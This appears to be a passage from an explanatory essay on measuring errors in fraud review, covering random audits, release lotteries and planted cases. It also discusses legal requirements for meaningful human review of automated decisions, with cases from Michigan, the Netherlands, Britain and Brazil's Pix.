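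The comparison counts A's own 100 declines in the model's favour, so it tests A and the model together. It requires random assignment and at least one lenient analyst, and it can't evaluate orders that the software declined before any analyst saw them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that contraction, in its original setting, showed that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

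Later researchers tried to fill in the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the model has all the information that the people had. If every analyst declines a certain kind of order, the firm has no approved orders of that kind to learn from. The researchers propose using agreement between experts as evidence, so that the model treats a case as bad if different analysts would all decline it. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a method of this type did best except in its known failure mode. The danger for a fraud team is that analysts might agree because they share the same prejudice, as could happen with the depot orders.

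More recent work puts more emphasis on how much a firm can know. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only upper and lower limits on a model's performance when the people deciding had information that the records lack, such as what an analyst learned by phoning a customer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new statistical methods that improve on the rules of thumb in use. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed these methods and demonstrated them in a criminal justice setting.

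Another common correction gives extra weight to the kinds of cases that rarely enter the training data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' findings, and it did not improve the alerts. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave the least weight to the payments that looked most like fraud. It worked in a separate test where the training cases were a random selection of payments above €500. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) found that this kind of weighting poorly estimated the fraud rate among the highest-scoring payments in a public card dataset, and that matching each payment to a similar one did better.

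These failures don't show that weighting is unreliable in general, because in both cases the researchers had to work out the selection probabilities afterwards, for a system that chose cases based on their scores. A firm that selects some cases at random knows the selection probabilities exactly.

### Random audits of approvals and closed alerts

In a random audit, the firm draws a sample of cases that nobody would otherwise look at again, such as automatic approvals or alerts closed by an analyst or an agent, and has someone investigate them properly. If an audit of n cases finds no missed fraud, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

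1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If an audit of 300 closures finds no missed fraud, the firm can be 95% confident that the missed-fraud rate is below about 1%. One missed fraud would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%. Rarer frauds require much larger samples. To show with the same confidence that the fraud rate among approved card payments is no higher than the European average of 0.015%, a firm would need about 20,000 audits without a single fraud.

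The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every fraud in the sample. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, 300 audits that find no fraud show only that the miss rate is below about 1.4%. An auditor who works from the same summary as the first analyst may miss the same frauds, so the audit should start from the original records and, where possible, a call to the customer.

A decision record published by Deng shows how a firm could use such audits. On the first day of a test with real online payments and simulated audits, the system had results from 6,643 earlier audits, including 85 missed frauds (1.3%). The upper limit on the miss rate was 1.9%, just under the firm's limit of 2%, so the system could approve low-scoring payments automatically. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, sent the other 490 to analysts, and selected 308 of the approved ones for audit. People therefore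 reviewed 798 payments (24% of the total). Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be fraudulent.

On the same dataset, auditing too few or too many payments increased the total review workload. When outcomes arrived three days late, the workload was 27% if the firm audited 5% of payments, 23% if it audited 10%, and 38% if it audited 30%. Delay can matter even more than the audit rate. On a dataset of cryptocurrency payments, the system could automate 75% of payments when outcomes were immediate, but only 42% when they arrived seven time steps late.

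Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that such checks are practical. They argue that investigators would ignore requests to look at payments that are probably genuine, and that each such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined. Research on the idea continued, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) added a component that selects payments for investigators to label. Managers can reduce the conflict between audits and reviews of riskier payments by giving audits their own staff time, instead of mixing them into a queue that analysts must clear by a deadline.

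### Letting some declined payments through

An analyst auditing a declined payment can sometimes find out whether it was genuine, for example by reaching the cardholder. An online merchant often can't do this, but it can approve a small random share of the payments it would have declined and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute.

Each released payment then represents others like it, counting 1/π times if its chance of release was π. Suppose a merchant would have declined 10,000 low-value orders but releases 2% of them, or 200. If 12 prove legitimate, each represents 50 orders, so the merchant would have declined about 600 legitimate orders. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 12 orders, with a 95% interval of about 310 to 1,020.

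A firm can use the same weights to calculate what share of fraud a model catches. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. The firm releases 5% of these, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each counts as 20 payments, so they represent 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the released payments, the firm would know about the 10,000 but could not calculate the percentage. It can also use the weighted payments to train the next model and to test any number of other models or thresholds.

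A lottery that gives every blocked payment the same chance of release wastes money on obvious frauds. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the blocking threshold and very few at the highest scores. Under the merchant's weights from the earlier experiment, releasing a $40 order costs about $111 more on average than declining it if the chance of fraud is 94%, but only about $14 more if the chance is 30%. The same budget pays for about eight times as many releases near the threshold, where the results are also more likely to change the merchant's policy.

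Very small release probabilities make performance estimates unstable, because a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe calculated its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever one of these heavily weighted payments entered or left the window.

The firm also has to make the random choice once per customer session instead of once per payment. A criminal whose card fails will often try again, and if each attempt had a 5% chance of release, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The calculation also requires independent pieces of evidence, and repeated attempts are not independent.

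Limiting the lottery to small orders keeps losses down, but the results then apply only to small orders. A declined order for $2,000 had no chance of release, so weighting the released orders cannot correct for its absence. Merchants can treat the losses as a research expense, and in Manapat's example a firm's risk team allows $10,000 a month. When a bank suspects an authorised scam, however, its own customer could lose the money, so the bank would do better to investigate a random sample of refused payments by telephone, or to reimburse any victim of the test in full. A payment system could first try a lottery in *PixSim*, which records whether each simulated payment was fraudulent even if the policy blocked it.

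### Second reviews

In an independent second review, another analyst decides the case without seeing the first decision, which could otherwise act as an anchor.

The overlap between two analysts' findings gives a rough estimate of how many frauds both missed. Suppose both review the same 1,000 closed alerts. The first finds 40 frauds, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second analyst therefore found 28 of the first analyst's 40, or 70%. If the second analyst found 70% of all the frauds, the total is 35 ÷ 0.7, or 50. Together they found 47, so both missed about three.

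The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that the analysts' errors are unrelated, but a fraud that looks genuine in the records is likely to get past both. Second reviews also double the cost of each case they cover. On fast payments, they have to happen after the decision, because waiting for a second opinion would use up the hold window. They can still improve training and labels, but they come too late to affect that payment.

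### Rare targets and planted cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

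Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggest that rarity affects how readily people report a target more than how well they see it. Most attempts to correct this failed, but short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit carried over to periods with rare targets and no feedback. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses. An "undo" button might therefore be an easy way to prevent some errors.

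Airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. A fraud team that plants past cases to measure fatigue could similarly use them to measure the share of frauds that analysts catch and to make fraud less rare. In a batch of 1,000 cases with 10 frauds, adding 42 planted frauds would raise the share of frauds from 1% to 5%. At about 38 seconds each, the planted cases would take analysts 27 minutes to review.

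No published study appears to have tested the rare-target effect or planted cases on fraud analysts. The effect may not carry over to them, because reading an order's details for a minute is a different task from scanning an image for a few seconds. If it does, it should be moderate in a review band where 15% of orders are fraudulent, and stronger for people who audit automatic approvals. Those auditors may therefore be the most likely to miss a fraud, even though their clean results are supposed to prove that the system is safe.

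Planted frauds could also make analysts decline more honest customers, since the laboratory results suggest that people become more willing to report a target. The firm should therefore plant legitimate cases too, and count both missed frauds and wrongly declined legitimate cases. Planted frauds come from cases that somebody eventually recognised, so a good score on them doesn't show that analysts can catch a kind of fraud nobody has discovered yet.

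### What to record, and how to read overrides

These checks work only if the firm can reconstruct each decision. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* recommends recording review results in a structured form so that engineers can use them to correct labels, rules and thresholds. The table shows an invented record for one order.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
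| Why a person saw the case | Random audit, 2% chance | Gives the case a weight of 50 |
| Score and model version | 430, version 14 | Links errors to a particular model |
| What the screen showed | Order details first, then score | Separates the effects of different screens |
| First decision | Decline, after 31 seconds | Shows the analyst's view before the score |
| Final decision | Approve, after 44 seconds | Shows whether the score changed it |
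| Reason | "Low score, known device" | Allows a later check of the evidence |
| Action taken | Order shipped | Shows whether an outcome can exist |
| Outcome and date | Disputed on day 41 | Shows that the first decision was right |

For payments in the release lottery, Manapat also records the probability of release, the original decision and the action the firm took. A missing outcome should stay marked as unknown until the dispute period ends. A declined order's outcome should stay unknown even after that, unless someone establishes whether the order was fraudulent.

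Managers often look at the override rate, the share of cases in which analysts go against the model. By itself, this rate is a weak measure of decision quality. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two analysts who see the same cases each override 50, a rate of 5%. The first analyst corrects 40 of the model's errors and introduces 10, leaving 70 errors, while the second corrects 5 and introduces 45, leaving 140.

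An override rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that analysts accept whatever it recommends. The firm can tell which by planting cases that the model is known to get wrong. For ordinary cases, it should look separately at overrides in each direction, because no one may notice when an analyst wrongly declines many orders that the model recommended approving. One way to detect these errors is to include the declined orders in the release lottery.

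Such records also let managers monitor staff closely, down to the seconds spent on each order. If managers use them to rank or punish individuals, analysts have reason to escalate doubtful cases, copy standard reasons and follow the model, since nobody blames them for agreeing with it. The data would then be less useful for improving decisions. A firm can reduce this risk by telling analysts that it plants cases, showing them their own results first, and judging individuals only on enough comparable cases. Ten planted frauds would be too few, because an analyst who misses 3 of them could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

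### Comparing customer groups

Overall error rates can hide large differences between customers. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) warns that fraud models may make more errors for some groups than for others, but does not measure the difference. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not measure such differences either, calls for continued monitoring across groups of buyers and a way for customers to seek redress.

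Comparing how often a firm declines each group isn't enough, because the groups may have different base rates. A better question is how often it declines honest customers in each group, which again requires outcomes for declined orders. In this invented example, a merchant releases 5% of its declines:

| | Domestic cards | Foreign cards |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate orders approved normally | 99,200 | 9,400 |
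| Orders the policy would decline | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Released at random | 400 | 100 |
| Released orders that proved legitimate | 40 | 30 |
| Estimated legitimate orders among the declines | 800 | 600 |
| Share of legitimate orders declined | 0.8% | 6% |

The merchant declines foreign cards more than twice as often as domestic ones (about 18% of orders against 7%). But an honest customer with a foreign card is more than seven times as likely to be declined as one with a domestic card. Even allowing for the small number of released orders, the decline rate for honest customers with foreign cards is probably between 4% and 8%. The merchant can use its records to see whether the difference comes from the model, a hand-written rule or the analysts.

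Missed fraud is harder to compare across groups because the count depends on which customers complain. If customers in one group check their statements less often, less of the fraud against them will appear in the data, and the firm may conclude that its model protects them well. Calling a random sample of customers from each group would avoid this bias. For small groups, the firm may need to audit or release a larger share of cases. If the firm declines only 200 customers in a group, a 5% lottery releases 10 orders, too few to judge whether it treats that group fairly.

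## What the law asks of human review, and cases in which review failed

A merchant that finds it declines too many honest customers with foreign cards can change its policy, but it has little reason to reopen each declined order. The law determines whether a customer can insist on an explanation or a decision by a person.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

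There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that a law may authorise. Under all three exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their account, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

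Much of fraud prevention probably falls outside the article because its effects are too small. When a shop declines a $40 order, the customer is annoyed but can buy the item elsewhere. But a bank that freezes the account where someone receives their wages has almost certainly affected that person significantly.

The CJEU's case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA did not have to explain the refusal, and the lender could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

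The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on that factual finding.

Banks and shops also buy fraud scores from outside vendors, so the same reasoning could apply to them. At the online merchant, orders scoring above 617 are decided by the score alone. Analysts who saw the score declined only about 17% of orders in the review band, so they evidently had a real choice. A bank whose analysts refuse 98% of payments above some threshold has a weaker claim that its analysts make the decisions, even though an analyst's name is on every refusal.

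The court set no percentage, but planted cases could help show whether analysts are judging for themselves or just accepting the machine's decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EU's data protection board has consistently required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

In a 2025 case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that companies must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles they actually applied to that person's data, and that a bare formula is not enough. A feature attribution in plain language could supply part of such an explanation. It would show both honest customers and criminals, for example, that a new address and a new device raised the score.

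### Britain's law allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it automates a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

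Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a bank can't avoid the safeguards by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count.

In practice, the British approach moves human review from before the decision to after it. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 are legitimate. If a tenth of the honest customers object and reviewers correct 90% of those cases, they correct 90 of the 1,000 wrong refusals. Reviewing every refusal beforehand with the same accuracy would correct 900, but would take 10,000 reviews instead of 100 plus however many fraudsters object. Reviewing afterward takes far less work, but it mostly helps customers who know their rights and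 have time to use them.

### Checks on bank customers from July 2027

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), applies from 10 July 2027. Paragraph 5 of *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks and other covered firms use automated processes or AI to make decisions if they meet three conditions.

The first limits the system to data that the firm obtained through its legally required customer checks. The second requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. This intervention is meant to ensure that the decisions are accurate and appropriate. Under the third, the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the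 authorities, because a criminal who learned of a report could move the money.

The new regulation requires a bank to involve a person when it refuses a customer, and also when it accepts one whom the software rates as safe. The GDPR protects people from harmful automated decisions, so it does little to stop a bank from accepting a criminal as a customer.

This matters for sanctions screening, the subject of Huyut's experiment. If a language model wrongly clears someone on a sanctions list and the bank then opens an account for them, opening the account is a decision that requires human intervention. Checking a random sample of cleared alerts would help the bank estimate its error rate, but would probably not satisfy a rule that covers "any decision" of this kind. An employee who approves new accounts without seeing the cleared alerts would do little to improve accuracy.

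The list does not include closing a money-laundering alert on an existing customer when the bank changes nothing as a result, or holding one suspicious payment from an established account. Starling has not disclosed how far people review its agent's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agent's work the new rule would affect.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

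Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not those used to detect financial fraud. A model that only scores card payments for fraud is unlikely to count as a credit assessment anyway, and according to the preamble, systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not be high-risk. Article 14 therefore does not apply to most fraud models at banks and shops, and neither does the Act's right to an explanation, which covers decisions based on Annex III uses.

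The preamble doesn't justify the exclusion, but there are plausible reasons for it. Fraud models protect customers as well as firms, and European payment rules already require firms to monitor transactions. Detailed documentation or explanations could help criminals avoid detection. Article 14 requires that people can supervise the system, not that a person approve every payment, so some firms' worry that human oversight would slow payments down is a weaker reason.

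The main objection is that a false suspicion of fraud can do more harm than a bad credit score. Someone whom one lender considers a poor risk can try another, but if a bank records them as a suspected fraudster, other banks may refuse them too. The boundary is also hard to apply when a lender uses one system to judge both whether applicants can repay and whether they are genuine. The lender then has an incentive to describe as much of the system as possible as fraud detection.

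A different entry in Annex III, which has no exception for fraud, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that stops payments to suspected fraudsters fits this description. It is less clear whether the entry covers a model that only selects claims for staff to investigate. An agency could argue that the staff, not the model, evaluate eligibility. Claimants could reply that selecting a claim is the first step in revoking a benefit, and that the CJEU rejected a similar division between preparation and decision in SCHUFA.

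The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not those that profile individuals. A model that ranks claimants by their risk of fraud nearly always profiles them. The dispute is therefore about whether the benefits entry covers such a model.

The table below applies these rules to five invented cases in the EU. The answers are likely readings of the law, but courts could differ on several of them.

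| Automated step | GDPR Article 22 | Anti-money-laundering rule | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop declines a $40 order | Effect probably too small | Does not apply to the shop | No |
| A bank refuses a new customer as a suspected impostor | Applies | Needs human intervention from July 2027 | Usually no |
| A bank closes an alert and changes nothing | No harmful decision to contest | Not on the list | No |
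| An agency stops a benefit because of a score | Applies | Does not apply to the agency | Yes |
| A model selects benefit claims for investigation | Depends on how strongly staff follow it | Does not apply to the agency | Disputed |

The high-risk duties have not started yet, even for the systems they cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the previous date as 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a model in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the oversight duty applies.

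The same regulation changed two rules that matter for fraud teams now. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Many more organisations may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could use such data to check whether it wrongly refuses members of one ethnic group more often than others. Orrick notes that the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

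### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that it will achieve much in its present form.

The duty to make awareness of automation bias possible falls on the software's provider, but the organisation that uses the software matters at least as much. The bias arises there, and workload, incentives and training all contribute to it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but a bank's managers decide whether analysts have one minute or ten for each alert.

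The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that reviewers relied too much on a system, a regulator has to know which of its outputs were wrong, and for many decisions this is difficult or impossible to establish. In fraud review, the selective labels problem makes this worse. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and ask whether the law should regulate automation bias directly. Awareness alone seems a poor target, because an analyst may understand automation bias and still have no evidence with which to contradict a score.

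### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment benefits, in October 2013. The part that judged claimants used fixed rules, not machine learning. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and flagged any discrepancy. One rule spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who claimed benefits in January and started a job in March could appear to have hidden wages in January.

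The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes what followed, based on the claimants' allegations. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, in many cases to an online account the person no longer had a reason to check. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

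In the fully automatic cases, no employee looked at the evidence before the agency accused the claimant; in others, staff took some part. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 fully automatic findings, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement. A frequently quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automatic cases.

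These figures could make human review look either useless or very effective. An error rate of 44% is appalling for accusations of fraud. But if the cases that staff reviewed had the same error rate as the automatic ones, 85 of every 100 were false accusations and 15 were true. If staff also upheld all 15 true accusations, a 44% error rate means they upheld only about 12 of the false ones and dismissed the other 73.

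The two groups of cases more likely differed from the start. For example, staff may have received more cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. So although the comparison shows that a person's involvement didn't guarantee a sound finding, it can't establish how much a careful review would have achieved.

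An appeal procedure existed, but many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. Claimants' lawyers, a federal lawsuit in 2015 and a state audit exposed the errors before the agency did its own review. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

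The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Machine learning played a part. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff knew that the system had given an application a high risk score but received no information about why. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who could not see the indicators had no way to notice or discount the use of nationality.

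The model was only one cause of the affair. Investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because the parents used the same childcare agency. At the time, the authority and the courts read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid a minor part of the childcare costs, which made small mistakes ruinous. A caseworker who saw that a mother had made an honest mistake could still believe that the rules required full repayment.

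Appeals failed for the same reason. Parents could object and go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that the authority had largely blacked out, so they lacked the information they needed to contest the decision.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. A lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament then revealed the scale of the problem through persistent work. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee found that officials, legislators and courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

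Human reviewers were present throughout, so the affair is a harder test of human oversight than the Michigan case, where findings were automatic. Better on-screen explanations might have exposed the use of nationality, but they would not have changed the repayment rule.

### A British model and its fairness assessment

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Flagged requests go to staff, who decide whether to pay. In February 2024 the department assessed whether the model treated groups of claimants differently, and it released the assessment after a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

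The assessment found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model wrongly selected people from some groups for investigation more often than people from others. The department did not disclose which groups these were, saying fraudsters could exploit the details. It had not yet tested for differences by race, sex, religion and some other characteristics.

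The department saw no immediate concern of discrimination, partly because a person makes the final decision. Human review is a reasonable answer to the fear that the model refuses payments by itself, but it does not address the disparity in referrals. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one group and 2% in another, and staff clear 90% of these people in both groups. Staff prevent most wrongful refusals, which fall to 0.4% and 0.2%, but honest claimants in the first group are still twice as likely to be refused, and twice as likely to wait for money they need urgently.

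### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

The department's answer relies on the presence of staff, an argument that critics of human oversight distrust. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise public-sector algorithms. The research Green reviewed suggests that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore also do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend, and they shift responsibility for errors from the people who chose a system to the staff who use it.

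Elish (2019) describes the second effect in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A fraud analyst who approves a scam after 40 seconds may be blamed for it without anyone asking who set the threshold or the size of the team.

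*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also warns that human oversight may fail to protect people and could even make the effects on them worse. Before the AI Act existed, the European Parliament noted, in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and that people who rely on a system lose chances to practise their own skills.

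Defenders of human review can reply that the failures above resulted from how particular reviews were set up. Michigan's automatic cases had no reviewer. The Dutch caseworkers were not given reasons for the scores and believed they had little power to be lenient. By contrast, the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had information besides the score and were allowed to disagree with it, and they caught many of the faulty scores. On this view, review works if the reviewer has the authority to change the result, independent information, enough time, and a manager who accepts disagreement.

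Time is the easiest of these to check. If one person must review 600 refusals in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds. The reviewer could make ten-minute calls to customers in at most 48 cases, or 8%, and only by doing nothing else. A bank with these numbers could not credibly call its review meaningful for disputed scams, whatever formal authority it gave the reviewer.

The reply is persuasive about what good review requires, but it does not settle who must prove that review works. Allegheny shows that informed staff can catch a model's errors, but not that staff at a given bank or agency do. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit both for public approval before it starts. A fraud team could use planted cases to produce evidence about its oversight. If reviewers correct few of the model's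 errors, the agency needs a better model or different rules, because requiring another sign-off would not help the people the agency accuses.

### Seven days to contest a fraud mark on Pix

Appeals are the last protection when a reviewer has made a mistake, or when nobody reviewed the case. Brazil's central bank has recently written a detailed procedure for appeals. Since September 2025, a bank has been able to mark its own customer's taxpayer number when it links the customer to fraud. *PixSim* explains that the bank must then reject every Pix payment to or from that customer, apart from refunds. The mark lasts five years.

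Marking a customer is much more severe than refusing one payment. Pix carries nearly six billion transfers a month, and a street trader who can't receive them may lose most of the day's sales. Until September 2026, the rules gave marked customers no dedicated way to contest the decision.

Under a resolution of 18 September 2026, a bank needs grounds to suspect fraud before it makes a mark, and it is responsible for the mark afterwards. The customer can ask for a review, which the bank must finish within seven days. Veja's *Entenda as mudanças no Pix anunciadas pelo Banco Central* reports that the bank must remove the mark at once if it cannot confirm the suspicion.

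Such rules would have addressed part of the problem in Michigan, where MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply. A Brazilian bank must remove a mark it cannot confirm, and the deadline prevents it from leaving an objection unanswered. But the duty to notify customers of a mark begins only on 1 February 2027. Until then, some customers will learn of a mark only when their payments fail, as claimants in Michigan learned of the accusations against them when their tax refunds did not arrive.

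The bank that made the mark also reviews it, so the customer depends on that bank's willingness to admit a mistake. Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, but since 2019 it has not required a human to do the review. A bank could meet the seven-day deadline for answering an objection by running the same model on the same data again, and so repeat the original error.
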